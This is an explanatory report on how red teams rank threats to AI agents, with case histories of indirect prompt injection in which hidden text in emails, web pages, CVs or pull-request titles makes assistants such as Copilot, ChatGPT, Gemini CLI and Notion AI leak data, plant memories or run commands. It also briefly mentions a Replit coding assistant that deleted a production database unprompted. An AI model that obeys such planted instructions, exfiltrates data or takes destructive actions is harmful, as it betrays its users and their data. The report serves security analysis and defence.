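# Blind spots left when red-team severity rankings are wrong

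## How a severity ranking decides what gets tested

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find failures before adversaries or users do. Companies have long paid people to break into their networks and buildings. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, a post from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. If the team gets in, it has found a weakness, but if it fails, the bank has only some evidence that the vault can withstand the kind of burglar the team was imitating. A team using lockpicks and rope learns little about whether someone could talk a clerk into opening the door, so the bank has to decide beforehand which kind of burglar worries it more.

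AI agents make that decision harder. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a red team tests a plain language model by checking whether a prompt draws out harmful text, but tests an agent by checking whether a sequence of inputs across turns, tools and sessions draws out a harmful action. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a typical case in which an organisation is about to deploy an agent that handles email, schedules meetings and processes payments, and its security staff want to know what an attacker could make the agent do.

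Teams can't test everything, so they rank threats by expected severity and test from the top. If a serious threat is ranked too low, nobody tests it, and the lack of findings makes the low rank look justified. Developers seldom publish these rankings. Most of the public evidence concerns the ratings vendors give to flaws after outsiders report them, which is weaker evidence about how teams rank threats before testing.

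### More configurations than testers

An agent configuration is one deployed combination of model, tools, data access, outside inputs and approval rules. A company that offers three models and lets customers switch six tools on or off has 3 × 2⁶ = 192 configurations, and more if it also varies which mailboxes the agent may read or which actions need a person's consent. Testing the underlying model once is not enough to establish that all 192 are safe. Leon Staufer, who led a survey of deployed agents, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviour emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model.

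Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives some idea of the shortage of testers. The company conducted pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Its AI Red Team, which takes on "novel, high-impact" technologies and risk scenarios, ran more than 100 operations in calendar year 2025. These figures don't give the exact share of products the team tested, because the periods only half overlap and a single operation can cover more than one product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) counts just over 80 operations for more than 100 products at Microsoft up to October 2024. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the red team examines most of what ships.

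Automation helps red teams test more. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their team built a toolkit, PyRIT, because the growing volume and scope of the work made fully manual testing impractical. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports 674 automated attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, compared with the weeks a usual workflow takes. That figure comes from the developers of the tool that ran the attacks, and the target was a model rather than an agent with access to someone's email. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, nobody has formally compared the tool with expert human operators, and its developers concede that skilled people still do better on novel chains of exploits and on attack surfaces with little precedent.

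Current practice therefore divides testing between automated tools and people. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends running automated scans continuously and scheduling human-led exercises according to each deployment's level of risk. Every agent gets the automated scans, and a judgement of risk determines which ones also get human testing.

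### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection recurs throughout the public record on agents. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise the morning's mail. One email, from a caterer, ends with white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to put "bring a cake" in the calendar for Friday. The user cannot see the text, but the agent reads it, and on Friday she gets a reminder she never asked for. The caterer did this by sending an email, without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

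The trick works because the user's request and the email's contents reach the model as one stream of text, and language models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, often have trouble distinguishing instructions from data. Their example uses the same mechanism, with a scammer instead of the caterer and a malicious link instead of the cake. The harm grows with what the agent is allowed to read and do, so the same flaw can be a nuisance or a disaster depending on the configuration.

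A planner learns little from asking whether an agent is vulnerable at all. The UK's AI Security Institute reports an exercise in which participants submitted 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks. Only about 3% (over 60,000) succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke their policies on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. If almost every agent fails against a persistent attacker, a useful ranking has to depend on who would want to attack, what content would carry the attack, and what the agent could then do for the attacker.

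Checking properly whether an attack worked also takes time. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a response that appears to comply does not prove the action took place, and that the response may omit real effects. The tester therefore has to inspect every tool the agent can use, such as the calendar.

### From a list of threats to a test plan

The ranking begins with a threat model, a written list of who might cause harm, how, and with what result. CSET gives an example entry for a company's email assistant that can read, write and send mail and has access to private company data. Attackers who know something about how the assistant works exploit the fact that it follows hidden instructions, and unauthorized people obtain the company's financial information or customer lists.

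Next the team scores each row for likelihood and impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with impact, by asking what the system can do and where people will use it, and then working backwards to the routes an attacker could take. The system's limits can also rule out some routes. For example, if a small model cannot read base64, a way of encoding text, testing it with attacks written in base64 would waste effort.

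The team then combines the two scores, usually by multiplying them, to get a rough expected harm. A configuration with several threats can take the score of its worst one. The team sorts the configurations, counts its tester-weeks, and draws a cutoff where the weeks run out. Below the cutoff nobody tests in depth. Here is a miniature version with invented scores from 1 to 5 and a budget of two tester-weeks:

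| Configuration | Likelihood | Impact | Product | In-depth test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent that reads suppliers' invoices | 3 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Customer-service agent that can issue refunds | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Coding agent that reads public bug reports | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Mail assistant that can write to the calendar | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |

If somebody had given the coding agent a 3 for likelihood instead of a 2, its product would be 15, and the team would spend the week testing it and leave the customer-service agent untested. Likelihood is scored on a five-point scale, and the scores are mostly opinion, so a one-point disagreement can change which system gets tested.

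Few organisations are as explicit as the table. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) recommend something close to it. Because the risk surface is broad and red teaming is expensive, they want teams to weigh quantified risk against likelihood of exploitation and target the highest. They recommend this because they think AI red teams mostly don't do it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, when a conventional security team would agree its scope and threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's framework that implicitly prioritises severe harms but shows no sign of severity or probability scores. At Microsoft, product staff answer a few fact-based questions, and a set of rules then assigns a risk level and the matching requirements.

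All of these are severity rankings in effect, since each one directs the testing budget to some systems ahead of others. Implicit rankings are harder to check afterwards because nobody wrote down a number.

### Two hundred configurations and forty tester-weeks

In a larger invented example, an organisation has 200 agent configurations, and 20 of them have a truly severe problem. The organisation doesn't know which ones or how many. It ranks all 200, tests the top 40 in depth, and leaves the other 160 untested. At one tester-week each, the 40 tests take roughly one person's working year. For simplicity, a week of testing in this example always exposes a severe problem if there is one, though real testing is less reliable. Automation may shorten the time each test takes, but that only moves the cutoff unless the organisation can then test all 200.

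The case for ranking is strong. If the organisation chose 40 of its 200 configurations at random, it would find on average 20 × 40/200 = 4 of the 20 severe ones. A perfect ranking would find all 20 and leave half the budget over. A ranking beats random selection if it puts more than four of the severe configurations above the cutoff, which is not a demanding standard for people who know that a payments agent can do more damage than a calendar assistant. Scores that carried no information would match chance on average, so a ranking would do worse on average only if it tended to place severe configurations below less severe ones.

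More generally, each configuration has a probability *p* of having a severe problem and would cause harm *h* if it does. The expected harm caught by testing any 40 configurations is the sum of *p* × *h* over those 40, which is largest when they are the 40 with the highest products. So testing from the top of the ranking is the best use of the year if the scores are right, each test takes the same resources, and a finding in one configuration gives no information about the others.

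Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that starting from impact makes useful findings more likely, but they base this on experience from their operations, not on a trial against random selection.

This approach depends on the scores being right, but they can be wrong even when a team assigns them carefully. The sum of *p* × *h* doesn't include the value of discovering those errors. A team that uses it to choose tests learns a lot about 40 configurations and nothing about the other 160, including how many of the 20 are among them.

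### Three errors that leave a severe threat untested

A team can list a severe threat but leave it untested because it scored the threat too low. For example, the mail assistant's team might have listed "hidden instructions in email" but given it a 1 for likelihood because it assumed no outsider would bother. Since the threat is on the list, anyone who doubts the score can challenge it.

A threat can also go unscored because somebody ruled it out of scope. Security teams agree rules of engagement with the host organisation before they start, and Sinha and colleagues list the scope and threat model among the things these rules cover. There are good reasons for this, including legal ones. But if the rules assign incoming mail to the department that runs the spam filter, the agent's testers won't test the caterer's email, however dangerous they think it is. The exclusion is written down, though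 perhaps in a different document from the scores.

A threat can also be missing from the ranking entirely. CSET notes that a tool for tricking an office assistant into leaking data will not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user. A team that considers only attackers will leave that second risk off its list.

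Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that in-house red teams are often criticised for favouring the developer's categories of harm over those that users might describe. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) adds that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models. If a threat is never listed, later reviewers will find neither a score for it nor a record of a decision to exclude it.

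Better scoring can move a low-ranked threat up the list, but it doesn't help with a threat that is missing from the list or one that the rules of engagement forbid the team to test.

### Planning ranks and triage ratings

The rankings discussed so far are planning ranks, which are judgements made before testing about problems nobody has yet found. Triage looks similar, but it happens after an outside researcher reports a flaw to a vendor. The vendor's staff decide whether to accept the report or close it and how urgently to treat it, and they often assign a severity rating.

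Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI flaws, its AI "bug bar", to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing the impact of reports. Its response centre uses the published table as a guideline for triage, and staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. The centre processed over 11,000 submissions in 2025, but Microsoft does not separate AI reports from those about other software.

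Triage ratings reach the public because the person who reported the flaw can publish the exchange, and later events can show who was right. Planning ranks mostly stay inside the company, so outsiders hardly ever learn what a developer decided not to test. Even test results are often unpublished. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and finds no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no public information on third-party testing for 23.

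A flaw that a vendor rated low and later had to treat as serious is only indirect evidence about the ranks used in planning. The inference has some support, because triage and planning both weigh likelihood and impact, and Microsoft aligns its taxonomy for tracking risks before release with the bug bar it uses in triage. The planner is also probably wrong at least as often as the person doing triage, who has a specific report, often with a working demonstration, while the planner has only a row in a table. However, the vendor has a reason to give low ratings in triage that a planner with a free tester-week does not have, because a high rating commits the vendor to urgent engineering work.

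## Threats rated low that later proved serious

Indirect prompt injection has a longer public history than most threats to agents. Several vendors closed a report about it or rated it low, then changed their minds. Each reversal leaves open whether the original rating was wrong from the start or became outdated when the product gained a new tool. More careful scoring would prevent the first problem, but the second requires someone to score the threat again after each release.

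### What researchers and red teams knew in early 2023

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first academic description of an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material a language model is likely to retrieve, and so reaches other people's sessions. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that an attacker would type to the model directly. They demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves.

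The paper outlines several flaws that appeared in products over the next three years. It describes assistants that read emails containing instructions, then look up personal data and send it on. It also describes an injection that copies itself into a model's memory and so survives into later sessions, and instructions planted in public code repositories. The paper addresses likelihood as well as impact, arguing that the method would attract attackers because it takes little skill or money and almost no knowledge of the model. But it offers demonstrations and qualitative observations, so a planner in 2023 could not have taken a success rate from it.

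OpenAI's own testers had also found the threat before launch. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services. It wrote that its red teamers had discovered ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to "perform sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent emails. OpenAI said it was using the findings to restrict risky plugin behaviour and to decide how gradually to release the feature. If OpenAI went wrong afterwards, it either gave the threat too low a priority or chose an inadequate remedy.

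In the announcement, OpenAI also said that its browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, which reduced some classes of risk without eliminating them. For the retrieval plugin, which searches a user's files, notes and emails, it named data authorization and privacy as the main risk, reasoning that the plugin has no external effects. OpenAI did not mention, in either passage, that the fetched material could contain hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues, in a revision of their paper that already covers plugins, name this same retrieval plugin as a possible route for an injection.

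An application can also leak data just by fetching a page, because the address it requests can carry that data to whoever runs the server. Researchers later showed that they could take private data out of ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Notion this way, without the assistant submitting a form or sending an email.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection closely on his blog, wrote in April 2023 that he was confident OpenAI was thinking about such attacks, but he was most worried about the growing number of ways to combine plugins. Tools matter so much to the severity rating because, as he said in The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*, prompt injection turns "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability" once a model can trigger them.

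In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison (2023) described the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen, demonstrated in May by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger used one plugin to open a web page containing instructions and a second to fetch the user's latest emails, which the first plugin then sent out. The attack needed both plugins because the web plugin had no access to the mailbox and the mail plugin would not normally open an outside web page. A team that tested each plugin alone could therefore have passed both.

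OpenAI did act on individual plugins, but others remained vulnerable. It removed one called Chat with Code after a user reported that ChatGPT had posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without being asked. According to *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the removal came a few hours after the story reached the front page of a popular technology forum. OpenAI's reason was that the plugin broke a policy requiring the user's confirmation.

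A low rating for attacks using hidden text was defensible while chatbots had no tools, because the text could do little more than mislead the person reading the answer. The rating became outdated in the spring of 2023, when the same model gained access to mailboxes. OpenAI was adding the tools itself, and its red team had already described what an attacker could do with them, so the company had the information it needed to raise the rating at launch.

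That doesn't prove OpenAI ranked the threat low, because a company can rank a threat high and still fail to fix it. OpenAI has since called robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem", and no outsider has seen the scores it used in 2023. The individual reports that researchers have filed since 2024 are better evidence, because the vendor's first decision is public for most of them.

### Two reports from 2024 that showed only part of an attack

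On 17 January 2024 Rehberger told Microsoft that its workplace assistant, Copilot, was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, which hides data in characters that do not show on the screen. Microsoft's security response centre closed the ticket as low severity the next day, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot: From Prompt Injection to Exfiltration of Personal Information*. He objected that the severity would not be low if an attacker combined the trick with others, but got no answer. On 10 February he filed a new ticket with a complete attack that took sales data out of Copilot, and three days later Microsoft opened an internal case.

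The internal case came only 26 days after the low rating. Rehberger reports no new Copilot tool in those weeks, so the change came from his demonstration. On the available evidence, the January rating was too low, though the mistake is easy to understand. A method for hiding characters does no damage on its own, and a triager who rates only what is in the ticket would reasonably rate it low. But Rehberger had told Microsoft how the method could become dangerous, and the centre could have tested that claim or asked him to.

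The ChatGPT memory case began a few months later and took longer to resolve. OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory feature, on by default, that carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. According to Futurism, OpenAI began testing it in February 2024 and released it more widely in September. In May, Rehberger showed in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, that an attacker could use a shared document or an uploaded image to add false memories to a user's account or delete real ones.

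OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, so it never received a low score that he could dispute. He replied that planted memories damage the integrity of the user's profile and of every later conversation, which ordinarily counts as a security matter.

In the same post, Rehberger reported that planting memories through a web page was much harder than through a document, apparently because OpenAI had quietly strengthened its browsing tool, the target of many public demonstrations the year before. He could find no equivalent protection for documents and images. If he read the behaviour correctly, OpenAI had defended the tool that had already caused it public embarrassment but not the newer routes to the same harm.

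In June the researcher submitted a complete attack. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a single visit to a hostile page could plant an instruction in the user's ChatGPT memory. The instruction would then send everything the user typed, and every answer, to the attacker in that conversation and all later ones. OpenAI fixed the flaw in its Mac application in September, about four months after it closed his first report.

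The attack combined a new weakness with an old one. In April 2023, Rehberger had reported that ChatGPT could leak data through the addresses of images it displayed. OpenAI introduced a partial fix in December 2023, but only for the web version. Rehberger warned then that the iPhone app was still exposed, and OpenAI later released Mac and Android apps with the same flaw. Before ChatGPT had memory, an attacker could steal the contents of only one conversation. Memory allowed the theft to continue across conversations, and Rehberger writes that this made the older flaw more severe.

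The rating of the leak reported in 2023 went out of date in 2024, when OpenAI changed the product around it and made the leak much worse. OpenAI's decision to close the report on planting memories in May 2024 is harder to excuse, because by then it also had the leak report and had only partly fixed the leak. The May report demonstrated only false memories, which someone reading it alone could call a question of model behaviour. Anyone who compared the two reports could have predicted the June attack.

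The September fix closed only the outgoing channel, so websites and documents could still write to a user's memory. In December 2024, the security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about another attack, which used ChatGPT's search feature. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, comments planted on popular sites could insert and extract memories, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote the advisory.

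### EchoLeak got a high rating

The best-known case, EchoLeak, did not start with a low rating. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, which Aim Security named, and showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's internal data even if the recipient clicked on nothing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft at the time and published only in June, after Microsoft had dealt with the flaw. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May.

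TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). No earlier, lower rating is known, so EchoLeak can't count as a triage mistake. Microsoft had also prepared for the threat by deploying a classifier to detect and block hidden instructions, and by January 2025 it had known about Rehberger's complete attack on Copilot for eleven months.

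*EchoLeak* (2025) shows how separate defences can fail together. It breaks the attack into steps, each of which got past a different safeguard. The wording of the email avoided the classifier, and a different way of writing a link avoided the link filter. The attack still needed the recipient to click, but the last steps removed that requirement by relying on automatic image loading and on a Microsoft web domain that Copilot's rules already trusted.

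If a planner had listed these weaknesses in separate rows, a gap in a link filter that still requires a click would get a middling score, and an over-trusted domain might too. Multiplying likelihood by impact for each row is a poor way to predict what happens when an attacker uses all the weaknesses in one email. It is unknown whether Microsoft's planners scored the parts this way, but the company's response centre had done so with ASCII smuggling a year earlier.

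"Real-world" in the paper's subtitle refers to the product, which was in commercial use. Aim's researchers found the flaw, and SiliconANGLE describes what attackers could have done with it.

### Gemini CLI went from Severity 4 to Severity 1 in 26 days

Google released Gemini CLI, an agent that reads and writes code from the command line, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that the agent could run an attacker's commands without the user noticing. The user only had to ask the agent about a folder of code containing hidden instructions and approve one harmless-looking search command. In Tracebit's demonstration, the agent sent the user's credentials to an outside server after two inputs.

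Google's vulnerability programme rated the report Priority 2, Severity 4 on the day it arrived, on scales where lower numbers are more serious. For 26 days that rating prompted no visible action. On 23 July the programme changed it to Priority 1, Severity 1 and passed the matter to the product team, who released a fix two days later.

Tracebit does not say why Google changed its mind. Several other people independently found at least part of the problem during that month, which may have helped, as may the approaching publication date.

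By default, the tool ran the agent without a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can do little harm. A severity score that assumes a sandbox therefore describes a configuration that new users would not have unless they changed the settings. The best defence of the first rating is Google's comment to Tracebit that its security model for the tool relied on sandboxing, and that users who declined it saw a permanent red warning. On that view, Tracebit had attacked a configuration that Google advised against.

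Gemini CLI is the clearest case of a rating that was wrong on the evidence available at the time. It could run commands from its release, and nothing in the timeline suggests that it gained a more dangerous tool between June and July. The problem was also avoidable. Tracebit tried the attack on two competing products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable, because both checked commands more strictly and their models better resisted the injected instructions.

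### The same attack pattern received three different verdicts

Security researchers kept finding the same weakness elsewhere. In August 2025 Rehberger published findings against one agent after another, and Willison collected them in *The Summer of Johann*. The entries for three consecutive days cover OpenHands, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. By then vendors could no longer treat such reports as a surprise.

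That October another researcher, Aonan Guan, reported that he could hijack an Anthropic tool that reviews proposed code changes for security problems. The attacker writes instructions into the title of a proposed change, and the tool reads the title during its review and publishes the project's secret keys in its reply. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University got similar results with Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings.

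The companies judged the flaws differently. Anthropic scored its flaw at 9.3 on CVSS, then raised the score to 9.4 after asking whether the technique could also reach GitHub access tokens, which it could. It then paid Guan $100. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. GitHub closed the report as "Informative", saying that the issue was already known and its staff could not reproduce the attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports Anthropic's question about the tokens. The other details come from Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces.

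GitHub reopened the case after Guan took apart the agent's published code and showed that it contained filters meant to prevent exactly this theft. The company had added three layers of protection for the agent's credentials, and he had got through all of them. Building those defences meant GitHub already considered the theft serious, so closing the case the first time looks wrong even on what it knew then. GitHub only partly changed its mind, paying $500 in March 2026 but still describing the exposure as a known architectural limitation.

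Real differences between the products may explain some of the disagreement between the three verdicts. With Anthropic's and Google's tools, an outsider's contribution can trigger the agent automatically. With Copilot, somebody on the project has to assign the task to the agent first, though Guan hid his instructions so that this person would see only an innocent request. Exposure also depends on how each project sets up its automation, since GitHub by default withholds secret keys from changes that outsiders propose. A triager could rate the attack as less likely because of these conditions, but they don't obviously explain the gap between "Critical" and "Informative".

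Anthropic's case is different because the flaw had a high severity score from the beginning, yet this did not lead to a large reward or a public warning. The Next Web reports that none of the companies published an advisory or requested a CVE, the public catalogue number that lets security software recognise a flaw. Customers running an older version therefore had no ordinary way to learn that they were exposed.

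The size of a bounty is a poor measure of severity, because payments also depend on which products a programme covers. Guan quotes Anthropic as saying that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a decision about scope, so an audit of Anthropic's severity scores alone would find nothing to correct. It is also a poor fit for a tool whose job is to read code from strangers. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation and blocked the single command Guan had used, while Google added instructions on how its agent should behave. According to SecurityWeek, Guan believes neither company removed the broad access that made the attack possible.

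### The threat's standing in late 2026

Vendors once treated indirect prompt injection as a curiosity but now take it seriously. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated red team, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for these attacks on OpenAI's browser agent before criminals find them. The threat was previously one item in a launch announcement, and now it in effect has its own testing programme.

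OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, issued a new edition of its report on agent security in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP listed plausible threats in the 2025 edition, but in the 2026 edition it could cite catalogued flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risks on its list for agents.

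Six out of ten is a count of categories, so it doesn't mean that prompt injection caused 60% of incidents. Some of the most striking incidents in Help Net Security's account had other causes. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing key to put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a component of many agent systems, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In 2025 a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database with no attacker involved. OWASP includes the Replit case because an injected instruction could have exploited the same excessive permissions. That is a reasonable argument about exposure, but the deletion was still not a prompt-injection attack.

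Evidence of real attacks by this route is thinner than the headline suggests. The Next Web writes that attackers are already exploiting such flaws. In one case it describes, they altered an AI purchasing agent's memory to show an approval limit of $500,000 instead of the real $10,000, and the agent approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article names neither the company nor the investigators, so the case is hard to check. Most public evidence still comes from researchers who attack products in order to report the flaws.

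The evidence that these attacks work is much stronger. The same article cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Like the AI Security Institute's exercise, the review shows what a determined attacker can do, but not how many attackers will try.

Help Net Security also describes two rules of thumb that security staff now use to judge a configuration. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its owner's data after reading one malicious document. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent can work without human approval if it has at most two of these properties.

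Either rule would have flagged ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, when plugins let it read a stranger's page, open the user's mail and send data out. Both rules are crude, since they ignore how well an agent resists injected instructions and how valuable the data is. But they depend on the configuration, which changes on a known date, when somebody switches on a tool. A team can rescore the configuration then, without waiting for a researcher to demonstrate an attack.

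### Two closures where the triager never reached the question of severity

In December 2025, PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI products other firms use, found that the AI assistant in Notion, an application for notes and shared documents, could leak a user's documents. A job applicant's CV could contain hidden instructions that made the assistant insert an image into the employer's hiring records, and loading the image sent the contents of those records to the attacker. Notion asked the user to approve the change but had already saved it, so the attacker had the data before she answered.

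According to PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, the company reported the flaw on 24 December through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for vendors, and learned on 29 December that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion's staff contacted PromptArmor the same day to explain that HackerOne's team had made the decision before the report reached Notion, and Notion had a fix in place that night.

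The closure was wrong given the evidence already public at the time. In September 2025, one day after Notion released the agents, Willison described a similar attack by another researcher, Abi Raghuram, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*. That attack also used a hidden instruction in a document, but it sent the data out through the assistant's search tool. Notion's agents had all three properties of the lethal trifecta from the day they were released.

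However, the case is weak evidence of how Notion itself ranked the threat. The people who closed the report worked for another company and may have known little about the product. Notion's own staff treated the report as urgent when they saw it, but it was already public by then, so nobody can tell how quickly they would have acted on a private one.

The other case concerns ChatGPT. Adam Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes receiving an answer that contained detailed medical information unrelated to anything he had typed or uploaded. He first labeled the problem prompt injection, although none was involved. He reported to OpenAI, through the Bugcrowd platform, that he was seeing another user's data. The reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact.

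OpenAI reopened the case after Uzonyi filed further reports. A broader internal review had confirmed a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". The company fixed it, rated it P1, the most urgent level on Bugcrowd's scale, and paid $2,000. His chronology has no dates, so the length of the delay is unknown.

His account contradicts itself on the most important point. The abstract says OpenAI confirmed that the data was authentic and belonged to another user, but the body says OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the answer contained personal information. The second version matches the company message he reproduces, which mentions only output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". OpenAI did find and fix a flaw it considered urgent, but he is inferring that the flaw exposed a real patient's records.

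The first decision is more defensible here than in the Notion case, because language models often invent plausible details and someone outside the company cannot tell a fabricated medical record from a real one. The reviewer said the report did not contain enough information to replicate the finding. Uzonyi objects that replication was the wrong check, since only a comparison with the company's own records could show whether the data was real, and he had no access to those. If he is right, OpenAI had the decisive evidence from the beginning and the reviewer did not look at it. The report was closed as if the lack of a reproducible example showed that nothing had happened.

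### The low ratings that nobody writes about

The table sets out the six reports for which a vendor or its platform made a dismissive first decision and later changed it.

| Report | First decision | Later decision | Delay | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, 2024 | Microsoft: low severity | Internal case opened | 26 days | Complete attack by the researcher |
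| ChatGPT memory, 2024 | OpenAI: model safety issue | Leak fixed | About 4 months | Complete attack by the researcher |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | Google: Priority 2, Severity 4 | Priority 1, Severity 1 | 26 days | No reason given |
| GitHub Copilot Agent, 2025–26 | GitHub: informative | Reopened, $500 paid | Not known | Researcher's analysis of the code |
| Notion AI, 2025–26 | HackerOne: not applicable | Fixed by Notion | 9 days | Publication |
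| ChatGPT user data, 2026 | OpenAI's programme: not reproducible | P1, $2,000 paid | Not known | Further reports, then an internal review |

In five of the six cases, the change followed extra work or publicity by the person whose report the vendor had rejected. That makes the cases possible to study, but also unrepresentative. Researchers have reason to publish when a rejected report later proves important, but not when a flaw rated low never causes trouble, and vendors do not publish those decisions either.

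These six cases can't give an error rate without the total number of low ratings that vendors made for threats of this kind. If vendors made 1,000 and only these six were wrong, the error rate would be 0.6%, and a planner might reasonably leave the triage process alone. If they made only 20, the rate would be 30% and the process would need rebuilding. The published histories would look the same either way. Microsoft's published total for 2025 can't be used to calculate the rate, because it mixes AI reports with reports about other software.

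The same selection also hides mistakes. Rehberger, Guan and Uzonyi kept going after a refusal. If a researcher accepted "low severity" and moved on, there would be no public record of the flaw, even if it was serious and is still there. There would also be no record of a threat that no outsider thought to look for. The six cases therefore exaggerate how often low ratings are wrong if a reader takes them as typical, but they probably also undercount the total number of wrong ratings.

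These cases also call for caution because nearly all the timelines come from the people who reported the flaws, some of whom sell security products. The dates are probably accurate, since the vendors could dispute them, and Google reviewed a draft of Tracebit's account before publication. The vendors' reasons for their ratings are mostly missing. A raised rating is also weaker evidence of severity than it seems, because a company may fix a flaw quickly to end bad publicity. None of the six reports identifies a victim, except perhaps the one on the ChatGPT data case. "Serious" here means that the vendor came to treat the flaw as serious, or that a researcher showed what an attacker could do with it.

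Finally, the public record contains almost nothing about the opposite mistake, rating a threat too high, because researchers have no reason to write it up. Some teams have presumably spent weeks testing threats they ranked near the top but never saw anyone attempt, time they could have spent on tests they never ran.

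## Why severity rankings go wrong

The published cases suggest five recurring causes of mistaken low ratings, and a reviewer can look for each of them in a team's own records without running a test. More generally, people who rate flaws disagree with each other, the scoring systems they use give conflicting results, and multiplying likelihood by impact can put two threats in the wrong order even when both ratings are correct.

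### Flaws scored one at a time

Most rankings score each flaw separately, although an attacker can combine several. Suppose a company's mail assistant obeys hidden text in emails. By itself, this flaw only lets an attacker add a calendar entry, so the team gives it a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1, for a product of 4. The assistant can also leak private data through the addresses of images it loads. The team rates this leak 5 for impact but 1 for likelihood, because no outsider seems able to make the assistant do it. Both flaws land near the bottom of the list, even though an attacker could use hidden text to trigger the leak.

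But an outsider could use hidden text to make the assistant load such an image. The combined attack is as likely as the hidden text and as harmful as the leak, so its product is 4 × 5 = 20. EchoLeak worked roughly this way. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about industrial control networks, where the damage often depends more on how attackers move between machines than on the severity of any single flaw.

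Scoring every combination isn't practical, since 30 flaws make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The usual rules also discourage it. Under CVSS, assessors should score the impact that a report substantiates and ignore consequences it only suggests, as Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) explain in *Narratives Mislead*. The rule makes sense because an imaginative assessor can extend almost any flaw into a total compromise. One report in their study showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that someone might use this to plant a login key. The vendor and the researcher agreed that the flaw disclosed no data, but every language model that produced a usable rating gave it the highest score for loss of confidentiality.

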